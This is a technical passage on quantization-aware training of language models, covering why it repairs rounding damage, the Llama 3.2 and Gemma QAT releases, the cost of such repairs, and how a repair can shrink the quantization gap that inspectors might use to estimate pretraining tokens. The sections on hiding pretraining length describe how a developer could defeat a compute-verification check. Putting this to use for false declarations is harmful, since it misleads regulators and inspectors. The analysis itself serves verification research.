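Meanwhile, the unrounded output has risen to 0.96, and the unrounded loss has risen from zero to about 0.013. With further updates, the first weight would cross back and forth, but the rounded model would have the better combination of weights for four out of every five updates.

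### The original model as a teacher

The loss in step 2 can be the usual one, which scores the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. A developer can also use distillation, in which the original unrounded model acts as a frozen teacher and the rounded model learns to reproduce its probabilities. A common distillation loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At each position in the text, it is

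Σi ti × ln(ti / ri)

where ti is the teacher's probability for token i and ri is the rounded model's.

Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rounded model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the text continues with the second token, the usual loss is the same for both models, −ln 0.3 or about 1.20. Training on that loss would push the rounded model to raise the second token's probability, which rounding hadn't changed. The distillation loss is about 0.04, and its gradient pushes the first token's score up and the third's down, leaving the second's unchanged. Distillation therefore concentrates on the damage from rounding, and at each position it uses the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of only the token that came next. It also doesn't need a training corpus, since the teacher can write the text. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu,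 Li et al., 2026) cites LLM-QAT as an example of such data-free distillation.

Distillation trains the rounded model (the student) to match the original model (the teacher). Its loss doesn't directly measure how well the latent weights work without rounding, and neither does the usual QAT loss.

### Does QAT find flatter regions?

PTQ raises the loss by roughly (s²/24) × Tr(H), where s is the rounding step size and H is the Hessian of the loss. QAT may therefore work by moving the weights to a flatter region, where Tr(H) is smaller. Xu and colleagues attribute a version of this idea to Javed and colleagues (2025), who treat rounding as noise added to the latent weights.

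A short expansion gives the reasoning. If e is the list of rounding errors, the gradient at the rounded weights is approximately

∇L(w + e) ≈ ∇L(w) + He + ½∇(eᵀHe)

with e held fixed in the last term. If every step drew new random errors, the middle term would average to zero and the last term would average to the gradient of (s²/24) × Tr(H). QAT would then act like ordinary training with a penalty on curvature, and would directly weaken whatever trace long pretraining had left there. But real rounding errors persist. In the one-weight example, the error keeps the same sign for as long as the weight stays on one side of the threshold, so the middle term doesn't average out from step to step.

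The evidence for flatness is mixed. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) presents an invented loss curve with a sharp, a wide and a flat minimum. The flat minimum has a higher loss before rounding, 13.0, but rounding raises it only to 13.8, the lowest of the three. The curve illustrates the idea but doesn't show that language models behave this way.

In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured curvature during QAT of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters by estimating the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along its principal directions and add up to the trace. In 3-bit training, the share of eigenvalues close to zero rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps, and the rest became smaller. The group interprets this as an obstacle, although it looks like the flattening that the theory predicts. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally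 common, so the weights were near a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others and training becomes very slow.

The remedy was to move the latent weights part of the way towards their rounded values at regular intervals. In a 2-bit model, moving them 40% of the way raised the largest curvature by 84%. Combined with added noise, the method trained up to four times as fast and improved results below 4 bits by up to 8.8%. If flatness around the latent weights were the main reason QAT works, a step that increases curvature should have made the results worse. The experiment does not rule out flatness as a contributor, because it measured speed and accuracy but not whether the finished models were less sensitive to other disturbances.

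### Does oscillation make the model robust?

Wenshøj and colleagues think the middle term is the one that matters. For their one-weight model with input x, the expansion is exact, and the gradient at the rounded weight is the ordinary gradient plus x²(Q(w) − w). The added term pushes the latent weight away from its grid value and towards the threshold, where the weight starts to oscillate. In their account, when many of a network's weights flip between neighbouring values throughout training, the network learns to tolerate either value.

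To test this, they isolated the push by training image classifiers with unrounded weights in the forward pass and adding a penalty whose gradient drives each weight towards its threshold. If oscillation is enough, this should match QAT. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning two pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where guessing scores 10%. Without rounding, ResNet-18 reached 88.5% and Tiny ViT 96.1%.

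| Network and format | PTQ | QAT | Oscillation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 35.6% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-18, 3 bits | 10.3% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-18, three values | 10.0% | 77.0% | 44.6% |
| Tiny ViT, 4 bits | 21.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Tiny ViT, 3 bits | 11.6% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Tiny ViT, three values | 9.4% | 73.5% | 13.5% |

At 3 and 4 bits, the penalty does as well as QAT. This is surprising, since a weight near its threshold has the largest possible rounding error. Its squared error is close to s²/4, three times the average of s²/12 for a weight placed at random in its cell. Either the curvature fell a lot or the errors began to cancel each other, but Wenshøj and colleagues did not measure which happened. With only three permitted values, the penalty does much worse than QAT, so QAT must do something else too, at least on the coarsest grids.

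Nagel and colleagues had earlier come to nearly the opposite view. They trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights on the ImageNet dataset, and about 5% of the weights were still oscillating at the end. The finished model scored 69.5%. Using a separate optimization to choose the final values of the oscillating weights raised this to 70.1%, so training had not found the best combination of values. Freezing weights once they oscillated too often, with a limit that tightened during training, gave 70.3%.

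A strict limit from the beginning gave only 69.2%, and damping the oscillations strongly throughout was also harmful. Wenshøj and colleagues cite such results as a sign that oscillation is necessary early on. They fit just as well with Nagel and colleagues' own explanation, that early freezing stops weights from moving to better grid values. Oscillation would then be a side effect of a search that is useful at first and wasteful later. Neither group tested language models, and part of the damage in MobileNetV2 came from a normalization method that most language models do not use. (The accuracies above are from after Nagel and colleagues had corrected for this.)

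### Pulling rounded weights back into a basin

In *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, Li, Ma and Cui (2026) start from the observation that training the unrounded model for longer and then applying PTQ often works less well than QAT. This suggests that QAT does more than give the model extra training, and neither flatness nor oscillation quite explains the difference.

They picture the loss as a valley with a river running through it. Ordinary training moves the model along the river. A nearly flat strip, the basin, lies on either side of the river, and the valley walls rise steeply beyond it. An unrounded model can sit anywhere in the basin with almost no increase in loss. But if the grid step is about as wide as the basin, rounding can put the model on a wall even though another grid point nearby is in the basin.

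A simplified version of their example has one coordinate y across the river, and a loss of ½ × (|y| − 0.6)² when |y| exceeds 0.6 and zero otherwise. The grid values are whole numbers, and the trained weight is at y = 0.55. The gradient there is zero, so more ordinary training would not move y. But 0.55 rounds to 1, where the loss is 0.08 and the gradient is 0.4. A QAT update with a learning rate of 0.2 moves y from 0.55 to 0.47, which rounds to 0, inside the basin. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the weight stops without oscillating. The curvature at the original trained weight was also zero, so measuring it would not have shown that rounding would raise the loss.

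Li, Ma and Cui prove a general form of this. If the basin is wide enough compared with the rounding error and its walls are steep enough, the rounded weights return to the basin within a bounded number of steps. The bound grows as the grid gets coarser, and beyond some coarseness there is no guarantee. These conditions are sufficient, but nobody can check most of them in a real network.

Comparisons with extra full-precision training give more direct evidence. For DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier with 5 million parameters, 3-bit GPTQ gave 56.8% accuracy on ImageNet. More full-precision training followed by GPTQ gave 56.7% in a single run, while QAT on the same grid gave 66.6%. On CIFAR-10, QAT beat the same control at 2 bits, by 87.9% to 84.5% for ResNet-20 and by 90.5% to 89.1% for ResNet-56, but the two were about equal at 3 and 4 bits. QAT's advantage over extra full-precision training therefore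 depends on the network and is clearest where PTQ greatly reduces accuracy.

Li, Ma and Cui's language-model test is less informative. They pretrained a Llama-style model with 213 million parameters, applied 4-bit rounding, and ran QAT on the same grid for 5% as many steps as pretraining. QAT moved the model a much shorter distance than GPTQ did, and in a direction about 92 degrees from GPTQ's. Two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the angle shows little more than that QAT didn't retrace the rounding. The short distance suggests that the measurement describes the latent weights, because no point on the grid can be closer to the original model than the one reached by rounding each weight to the nearest value. They call the experiment a single-seed diagnostic.

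### Descending the rounded model's loss

Li, Ma and Cui are also co-authors of *Beyond Shadow Weights*, which drops the assumption that the latent weights have to stay in a good region. Xu and colleagues follow only the rounded model. It stands still until a latent weight crosses a threshold, and then one of its weights jumps by a grid step, in the direction opposite to the update. For plain gradient descent with small enough steps, the change in the rounded model's loss is at most

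Σ (−s|g| + ½hs²)

summed over the weights that cross. Here g is the gradient for a weight at its rounded value, and h is an upper limit on the curvature for that weight. A jump certainly helps if |g| is greater than hs/2.

The one-weight example fits this exactly, with s = h = 1. The jump from 0 to 1 changes the loss by −0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25, and the jump back by −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25. Lowering the learning rate does not make either jump smaller. The bound also suggests that a repair could stop sooner in a model with high curvature, because the ½hs² term is larger. If long pretraining has raised the curvature, some of the damage might remain, although an upper bound isn't enough to establish this.

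Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, for 8,000 steps of one 512-token sequence each, or about 4 million tokens in all. They tracked the latent and rounded models separately.

| Format | Rounded loss before | Rounded loss after | Latent loss before | Latent loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 16.75 | 5.92 | 2.99 | 26.68 |
| 4 bits | 3.68 | 3.23 | 2.99 | 3.47 |

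In the 2-bit run, the latent model became far worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 11.9 with the model's roughly 150,000 tokens. Yet the rounded model, which is computed from the latent weights, improved enormously over the same 8,000 steps. An explanation that depends on keeping the latent loss low can't account for this run.

The 2-bit setting was deliberately harsh, with only three possible values per weight and one scale for each row of the weight matrix. The loss of 5.92 is still poor. The same effect was milder at 4 bits. Wenshøj and colleagues' results with classifiers show that the effect is common but not inevitable. After 3-bit QAT, the rounded ResNet-18 scored 85.7% and its latent version 16.9%. For Tiny ViT at 3 bits and ResNet-18 at 4 bits, the latent version was about as good as the rounded one. The oscillation penalty also kept the latent ResNet-18 at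 87.9%, as expected, since this method trains the unrounded model.

Xu and colleagues then removed the latent weights. Their alternative, QAR, stores only the grid values and moves each weight to a neighbouring value with a probability that depends on its gradient. On the Qwen model, it reached a loss of 5.75 at 2 bits, against 5.94 for QAT averaged over three runs. At 4 bits it was slightly worse, 3.28 against 3.23, and at 8 bits the two were equal. Because QAR has no latent weights, this is good evidence that the repair doesn't depend on them finding a flat region, and that a search over grid values guided by the rounded model's gradient is enough.

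This account seems the most convincing of the four for coarse grids. It is compatible with the others, since a search for lower loss after rounding may well pass through flatter regions or return the model to a basin. At 4 bits, the latent model changes much less, and the published experiments don't establish which process matters most there.

### What a smaller gap can mean

Because the quantization gap is a difference between two losses, it can shrink for several reasons. The model may have become less sensitive, so that the same rounding errors raise the loss less. The rounded weights may have moved to a better combination of grid values. Or the unrounded model's loss may have risen. Only the first requires a change in the curvature that produces the signal of long pretraining. The second happens in the two-weight example, where one update cuts the gap from 0.32 to less than 0.01 even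 though the curvature is the same everywhere.

The change in the gap for the 4-bit Qwen run can be divided in the same way. The gap fell by 0.93, from 3.68 − 2.99 = 0.69 to 3.23 − 3.47 = −0.24. The rounded model's improvement accounts for 0.45 of that change and the unrounded model's decline for 0.48, slightly more than half. The repaired model is still 0.24 worse than the original model, about a third of the initial damage. An inspector who receives only the latent weights and the repaired model can't compare the repaired model with the original, and would get a negative gap.

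Many QAT methods can also improve the grid. *WinQ* notes that a developer can train the scales together with the weights, as Nagel and colleagues did. A better scale reduces the damage by fitting the grid to the weights, which again doesn't require a flatter loss. Li, Ma and Cui kept the scales fixed, as did Xu and colleagues, so the gains in their experiments came from the weights alone.

It is still unclear whether QAT also lowers curvature in a heavily pretrained language model. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) lists two earlier methods, Q-BERT and HERO, that reduce curvature so that networks withstand PTQ better. But measurements made during QAT conflict. Xu and colleagues found that the loss of their 2-bit model was flatter around the rounded weights than around the latent ones, whereas in the *WinQ* experiments curvature rose as the latent weights moved towards their rounded values. The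 two studies used different models and training methods, and neither compared models with different pretraining lengths.

An inspector should therefore look at the rounded and unrounded losses separately before interpreting the difference between them. If both are low, the model may have become less sensitive to rounding, or its weights may just suit one particular grid. If the unrounded loss is higher than the rounded one, the latent weights are probably a by-product of QAT, and the gap no longer measures how fragile pretraining left the model. If the developer publishes only the rounded weights, the inspector can't make this comparison.

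## Released quantization-aware models and what the repair costs

Meta and Google have both released language models that went through quantization-aware training (QAT) after pretraining. For most of these models, the repair probably took well under 1% of the pretraining compute, so the compute required would not stop a developer from repairing a heavily trained model. The releases come as different kinds of file, and an inspector can measure the quantization gap on only some kinds.

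### Llama 3.2: QAT during post-training

In October 2024, Meta released 4-bit versions of its two smallest Llama 3.2 models, which have 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, for phones and similar devices. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) describes the recipe:

1. Start from the 16-bit model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
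2. Run another full round of supervised fine-tuning with QAT.
3. Freeze the resulting weights (the backbone) and run a further round that trains only LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices added to the frozen ones. The adapters stay at 16 bits.
4. Train the backbone and the adapters together with preference optimization.

The target format has 4-bit weights in groups of 32 for most of the network, and 8-bit weights for the embedding and output layers.

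Meta's model card, reproduced in ModelCloud's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, lists 370,000 GPU-hours for training the smaller model and 1,300 for its QAT version. For the larger model, the figures are 460,000 and 1,600. In both cases, the repair used about 0.35% as many GPU-hours as the original training. The true share is probably lower, because the 1,300 hours seem to include the adapter and preference rounds, and a chat model needs some rounds like these anyway. Meta also made the small models partly by pruning and by training them on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the 370,000 hours don't appear to include the training of those two models.

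Meta pretrained both models on up to 9 trillion tokens, which is up to 7,300 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 2,800 for the larger. Rounding should noticeably harm models trained on so many tokens per parameter, and the model card's test scores show that it did. SpinQuant, in the fourth column, is a stronger PTQ method that rotates the weight matrices to spread out unusually large values and then applies GPTQ.

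| Model and test | 16 bits | Plain PTQ | SpinQuant | QAT with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 1B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| 1B, IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| 3B, MMLU | 63.4 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 77.7 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| 3B, IFEval | 77.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |

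QAT recovered nearly all of what the smaller model lost on MMLU but only about half of what it lost on IFEval, where SpinQuant did better. SpinQuant took only 1.7 and 2.4 GPU-hours for the two models. QAT uses little compute compared with pretraining, but roughly 700 times as much as a good PTQ method.

On GSM8K, both repaired models scored slightly higher than their 16-bit counterparts, probably because of the extra fine-tuning. The 4-bit and 16-bit models started from a common checkpoint but were then trained differently, so an inspector who subtracted one model's loss from the other's would measure the effect of that training as well as the effect of rounding. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* documentation, the company quantized only the instruction-tuned versions, so the base models have no 4-bit release to compare.

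### Gemma 3: 5,000 steps towards the original model

Google's recipe for Gemma 3 comes closer to a pure repair. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google fine-tuned each of the four models with QAT for "typically 5,000" steps. It used the unrounded checkpoint as the teacher and trained on data resembling that of both pretraining and post-training.

The best-documented target format is Q4_0, popular among people who run models on their own computers. It stores weights in blocks of 32 with one scale per block, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, report that QAT reduced the "perplexity drop" at Q4_0 by 54%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and "drop" here means a fall in quality. For a small gap δ on top of a loss L, perplexity rises by

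e^(L+δ) − e^L ≈ e^L × δ

The rise is proportional to δ, so about 46% of the gap remained. An inspector who did not know about the repair could therefore underestimate the token count by a factor of several. Yvinec and Culliton don't give the perplexities or state which of the four models the 54% describes, so the size of the original damage is unknown.

The cost depends on how many tokens each step contained, and Google has not published that number. It is still possible to work out a range. Ordinary training takes about 6N operations per token. Distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, which has the same size as the student here, so it adds another 2N. If B is the number of tokens per step and D the number of pretraining tokens, the repair costs this share of pretraining:

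(8N × 5,000 × B) / (6N × D) = (4/3) × 5,000 × B / D

The last three columns of the table assume different values of B. The token counts are Google's.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share if B = 1 million | Share if B = 4 million | Share if B = 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 0.33% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 1,030 | 0.17% | 0.67% | 2.7% |
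| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 1,020 | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 520 | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.76% |

Pretraining the 27-billion-parameter model took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule. At 4 million tokens per step, the repair would have taken about 4.3 × 10^21. It would reach 1% of pretraining compute only if each step contained more than 21 million tokens. The shares in the table are somewhat too high because Google pretrained Gemma 3 by distillation, and the pretraining estimate leaves out the compute used to run the teacher model.

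Because D is in the denominator, if 5,000 steps are enough regardless of the length of pretraining, the repair is a smaller fraction of pretraining for a model pretrained on more tokens. Developers with more pretraining to hide would therefore need proportionally less repair.

QAT doesn't take much engineering either. The Gemma documentation's public tutorial, *Quantization Aware Training (QAT)*, turns an ordinary fine-tuning script into a QAT script with one change to the trainer. Its example, which runs for 500 steps on batches of eight short texts, is a demonstration and not Google's release recipe. In May 2025, the overview *Resource-Efficient Language Models* still listed "expensive pre-training" as a drawback of QAT, but a repair as short as Gemma 3's avoids that drawback.

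### Gemma 4: an undisclosed recipe and an outside comparison

Google has published much less about the repair of Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (June 2026) announced Q4_0 versions of all the models and a separate format for the two smallest, E2B and E4B, which are meant for phones. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the phone format as a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit weights with one scale per channel. This format shrinks the weights of E4B from 9.0 to 2.3 gigabytes, while Q4_0 shrinks those of the 31-billion-parameter model from 64 to 19.2 gigabytes.

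Google claims better quality than standard PTQ for these models but gives no supporting scores in its announcement or technical report. It has not published the number of steps, the batch size or the data. The technical report also leaves out the number of pretraining tokens, so nobody outside Google can work out how much training the repair took relative to pretraining or use these models to test an estimate of D.

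*QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's QAT models with other 4-bit versions of the same original models. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the 16-bit model's predictions on held-out text, which would be zero for a perfect copy. "INT4" here means 4-bit integers in groups of 64 weights, except in Google's version, which uses groups of 32.

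| Method | Training? | E4B, INT4 | E4B, Q4_0 | 12B, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | No | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| GPTQ | No | 0.031 | – | 0.041 |
| imatrix (a PTQ method for Q4_0) | No | – | 0.067 | – |
| Google's QAT | Yes | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| QUASAR | Yes | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.034 |

For E4B at Q4_0, Google's QAT removed 55% of the divergence caused by plain rounding. This is close to the 54% for Gemma 3, but the models and measures differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

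More surprisingly, PTQ methods, which involve no training, came closer to the original than Google's QAT in all three columns. Google's QAT compares better on benchmark accuracy. Over ten difficult tests, the E4B model averaged 38.1% at 16 bits and 30.6% after plain rounding to Q4_0. With Google's QAT it averaged 35.6%, level with QUASAR and slightly above imatrix at 35.2%. Divergence counts every departure from the original, including harmless ones, and Google may have trained on quite different data or with a different aim. Counathe and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which they had trained to reduce this divergence.

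PTQ has therefore become good enough at 4 bits that a small loss after rounding is not by itself a sign of QAT. The difference between PTQ and QAT grows at lower bit widths. For Llama 3.1 8B, Counathe and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.015 for GPTQ and 0.012 for QUASAR at 4 bits, 0.076 and 0.036 at 3 bits, and 2.38 and 0.105 at 2 bits.

### Getting more repair from fewer tokens

QUASAR's repair of the E4B model took about 600 million tokens and five hours. Counathe and colleagues don't state how many GPUs they used. If they used eight H100s, as they did when timing the method on another model, the repair took 40 GPU-hours. Gemma 4's pretraining token count is unknown, but Gemma 3 4B was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Repairing that model on 600 million tokens would have taken about 0.02% of its pretraining compute, including the compute for the teacher.

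The method improves the choice of grid at every training step. Standard QAT stretches each group's grid to include its smallest and largest weights, however extreme they are. QUASAR tries 15 narrower or equal ranges, from 30% to 100% of the full width, and cuts off the weights outside. For each range, it assigns the integers and then calculates the scale and offset that minimize

Σi hi × (ri − wi)²

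where wi is the latent weight, ri its rounded value and hi a running average of the squared gradient, which stands in for the curvature. It keeps the range with the smallest total. In a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B, 99.6% of the groups ended up with a range narrower than the full one.

This search accounts for most of the benefit. In a 2-bit test on a model of the same size, the divergence was 0.175 with standard QAT and 0.112 with the full method. It was 0.114 with the search but without the hi weighting, and 0.164 with the weighted calculation but without the search. Much of a modern repair can therefore come from the choice of grid.

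Counathe and colleagues' timings also provide a check on the factor of 4/3 in the Gemma 3 estimate. The teacher's forward pass accounts for 2N of every 8N operations, so it should take 25% of the time. On Qwen3-4B it took 13% (0.37 of 2.93 seconds per step), mainly because the backward pass was slower than its operation count suggests. Simulating the rounding took another 10%.

### Training only an adapter

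Developers can also cut the memory and time that a repair takes by training fewer numbers. After the Llama 3.2 release, the developers of the PyTorch software added a combined QAT and LoRA recipe to their tools, which PyTorch's *Speeding up QAT by 1.89x with LoRA* describes. If W is a frozen weight matrix and x the input, the layer computes

Q(W)Q(x) + BAx

where Q stands for simulated rounding. For a square matrix with d rows and columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. Only A and B change during training. With d = 4,096 and the r = 8 that PyTorch used, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

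An adapter this small can't simply undo the rounding. If the errors W − Q(W) are roughly independent random numbers, a standard result on random matrices implies that the best matrix of rank r can cancel only about 4r/d of their total squared size, which is 0.8% here. The adapter has to correct the few directions in which errors most affect the model's predictions.

PyTorch tested the recipe by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, with four A100 GPUs. The recipe trained 1.89 times as fast as plain QAT, used 36.1% less memory, and gave slightly better results. It recovered 68.7% of the rise in perplexity from rounding and 52.7% of the loss in accuracy when compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, but only 14.4% and 30.9% when compared with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the 68.7% came from using LoRA rather than from simulating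 the rounding. The experiment also began a new fine-tuning task, so it doesn't isolate how much pretraining damage an adapter can repair.

Adapters did less well in later experiments. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that removed the latent weights in *Beyond Shadow Weights*) repaired Qwen3.5-9B by distillation (2026). A rank-16 LoRA adapter cut memory use by a factor of 2.9, but the resulting model was worse than one repaired by training all the weights, and raising the rank did not close the gap. *QATFactory* exports ordinary low-bit files that need no extra operations, so the adapter has to be merged into the weights before the final rounding. PyTorch's adapter stays separate at 16 bits and is never rounded to the low-bit grid, which may be why it did better.

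EfficientQAT, an earlier method, saves memory in another way. Counathe and colleagues describe it as first training one block of layers at a time, then training only the grid steps for the whole model. With groups of 64 weights, the second stage trains one number per group.

### How common QAT is among open models

Google is the most consistent publisher of QAT models. It released QAT versions of every size of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and in October 2026 it did the same for *EmbeddingGemma 2*, a model that turns text and images into vectors for search. In 2025, *Resource-Efficient Language Models* expressed hope that other institutions would follow Google.

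However, most open models still rely on PTQ. In September 2026, *QATFactory* called it "today's dominant answer" to compression. Counathe and colleagues' list of public 4-bit models also suggests this, although they chose the models for a comparison, not as a survey. Their five versions of Qwen3.5-4B all came from third parties, and only one had gone through QAT. Both of their ready-made versions of Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, from NVIDIA and Red Hat, used PTQ.

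Newer hardware gives developers more reason to adopt QAT. NVIDIA's B200 chip has a peak speed four times as high in a 4-bit floating-point format as at 16 bits, but only if the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) are also at 4 bits, which introduces errors into both inputs of every multiplication. For Qwen3.5-9B, *QATFactory* reports that the best PTQ method averaged 65.4% over a set of benchmarks in the NVFP4 format and 56.4% in the coarser MXFP4, while distillation with simulated rounding reached 68.9% and 66.0%. Some developers pretrain in these formats from the beginning, and *QATFactory* cites large-scale examples for both. Such a model adapts to 4-bit rounding throughout training, so the gap an inspector finds at that precision doesn't measure the damage rounding would have done without that adaptation.

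### What the developer hands over

An inspector's options depend heavily on which version of a repaired model the developer provides. There are three kinds among the released models.

| What the developer hands over | Example | Loss without rounding | Loss in the target format | Position in the cell (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded QAT weights | Gemma's "unquantized" QAT checkpoints | Measurable, but for the latent weights | Measurable by rounding a copy | Measurable if the scaling rule is known |
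| Packed low-bit weights | Gemma's Q4_0 files | Not measurable | Measurable | Lost |
| Low-bit backbone with 16-bit adapters | Llama 3.2 with QAT and LoRA | Not measurable | Measurable with or without the adapters | Lost for the backbone |

Unrounded QAT weights are the most useful to the inspector, who can round them to any precision and compare losses. Google published them for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 so that users could convert them to other file types. But these weights are still latent weights, so their unrounded loss may have risen during QAT.

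The divergence also depends on how the conversion chooses its scales. Google's Q4_0 file for Gemma 4 E4B has a divergence of 0.088 from the original. The company Unsloth repacked Google's QAT weights into the same format and got 0.071. An inspector should therefore try several ways of choosing scales before attributing a measured gap to the model.

Packed weights contain only the stored integers and scales. The inspector can multiply them out to get a 16-bit file, but rounding that file with the stored scales returns exactly the same values, so the measured gap at the target precision is zero whether the model was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. The inspector can still measure how well the model predicts text and round the weights again to a coarser format.

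Whether removing the adapters undoes the repair depends on how the developer trained the backbone. In the Llama 3.2 recipe, QAT and preference optimization both changed the backbone, so removing the adapters does not restore the original model. PyTorch's recipe never changes the backbone. If a developer who used it provides the backbone at 16 bits, the inspector can remove the adapters, round the backbone and measure the gap as it was before the repair. If the developer provides the backbone only in packed form, the inspector can measure the rounded model's loss but has no unrounded loss to compare it with.

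Google and Meta also published ordinary 16-bit versions of these models. An inspector could round the weights of those versions and ignore the QAT versions, so the repair did not hide evidence of how long the models were pretrained. It can hide that evidence only if the developer withholds the 16-bit version.

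## How much of the signal is left at the repaired precision

Suppose a developer repairs a long-trained model, withholds the original 16-bit weights and hands over only the unrounded QAT weights. An inspector who rounds these to the target format will usually find a smaller gap than the original model had, and so underestimate the number of pretraining tokens. The size of the error depends on how much of the gap the repair removed and whether the remaining gap still grows with the length of pretraining.

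### How far the token estimate falls

If the gap grows as D^0.53, as *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports, and a repair removes a share r of it, the inspector's estimate D′ follows from

(D′ / D)^0.53 = 1 − r, so D′ = D × (1 − r)^(1/0.53)

The table applies the formula to a model that really read 15 trillion tokens.

| Share of the gap removed | Estimate as a share of the true count | Estimated tokens |
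|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 8.7 trillion |
| 54% | 23% | 3.5 trillion |
| 68.7% | 11% | 1.7 trillion |
| 90% | 1.3% | 0.2 trillion |

Google reported the 54% for Gemma 3, and PyTorch reported the 68.7% for a Llama 3 8B model with an adapter. A repair that removed about 70% would make the 15-trillion-token model look like one trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is the false declaration the inspector wants to catch.

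This calculation combines results that aren't directly comparable. The exponent comes from Pythia models rounded with GPTQ, while the two recovery figures come from changes in perplexity measured on other models and in other formats. The result illustrates how large the error could be but doesn't measure it for any model. The calculation also accepts the D^0.53 law as stated, although Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the learning rate accounts for much of the trend. Finally, it assumes that a repair removes the same share of the gap however long the model was pretrained.

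An inspector who knew about the repair could try to correct for it by multiplying the estimate by 4.3 if the repair removed 54% of the gap, by 9 if it removed 68.7%, or by 77 if it removed 90%. But the inspector would need the original model to work out what share was removed.

### The missing original

Google and PyTorch could state how much damage their repairs removed because they had an unrepaired model to compare with. The inspector has only the repaired model's own latent weights, and QAT has changed those too. What the inspector measures is therefore

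measured gap = (repaired loss − original loss) − (latent loss − original loss)

where the repaired loss is the loss after rounding. The first bracket is the damage that the repair left behind. The second is the change in the unrounded model during QAT, and the inspector can't separate the two.

In a made-up example, the original model has a loss of 2.50, plain rounding raises it to 2.70, and the repair removes 54% of that increase, leaving a loss of 2.592. The measured gap then depends on what happened to the latent weights.

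| Loss of the latent weights | Measured gap | Estimate as a share of the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 0.142 | 52% |
| 2.50 | 0.092 | 23% |
| 2.55 | 0.042 | 5% |
| 2.60 | −0.008 | No estimate possible |

The repaired model is equally good in all four rows. The latent loss might fall if QAT also gives the model useful extra training, or it might rise, as it did in the 4-bit Qwen model that Xu and colleagues trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, that switching off the rounding in a model trained with 4-bit weights and activations does not restore the performance of an ordinary model, and may even make the model worse.

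The inspector might try to predict the original loss from a scaling law instead. Chen and colleagues fitted one to ordinary 16-bit models:

L = 1.928 + 237.7 / N^0.3022 + 596.2 / D^0.3022

Predicting the baseline loss requires the number of pretraining tokens, D, which is what the inspector is trying to find. The predicted loss also changes very little with D at this scale. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it is only 0.06 lower at 15 trillion tokens than at 1.5 trillion. A different training corpus could easily move the loss by more than that, so a predicted baseline would introduce an error as large as the effect.

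### Training with rounding from the start

Even a small remaining gap could be useful if it still grew steadily with training length. The most systematic evidence comes from the same study by Chen and colleagues, who ran 268 QAT experiments on Llama-style models. The models in the main set had 74 to 595 million parameters and were trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, so D/N ranged from about 17 to 1,350. They used 4 bits for both weights and activations (W4A4), only the weights (W4A16), or only the activations (W16A4). For each setting, they also trained a 16-bit model with the same size, data and hyperparameters, and defined the quantization error as the difference between the two final losses.

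Their formula for this error is

δ = k × D^γD × (log₂ G)^γG / N^γN

where G is the number of values that share a scale. With one value per group the logarithm is zero, and so is the error, because every value then has its own scale. The table shows how strongly the error depends on the number of tokens.

| What the model rounds to 4 bits | Fitted γD | Average rise in error from 10 to 100 billion tokens |
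|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | 0.0745 | 22% |
| Weights only | 0.1610 | 43% |
| Activations only | 0.0331 | 12% |

The error grows with training length. Earlier formulas for QAT omitted the number of training tokens, and adding it and the group size cut the formulas' average prediction error for the weight-only models from 19.3% to 5.2%. The 22% for W4A4 understates the effect on weights, because activation errors were larger in these models and grew more slowly. For a format like Q4_0, which compresses only the weights, 43% is the better comparison.

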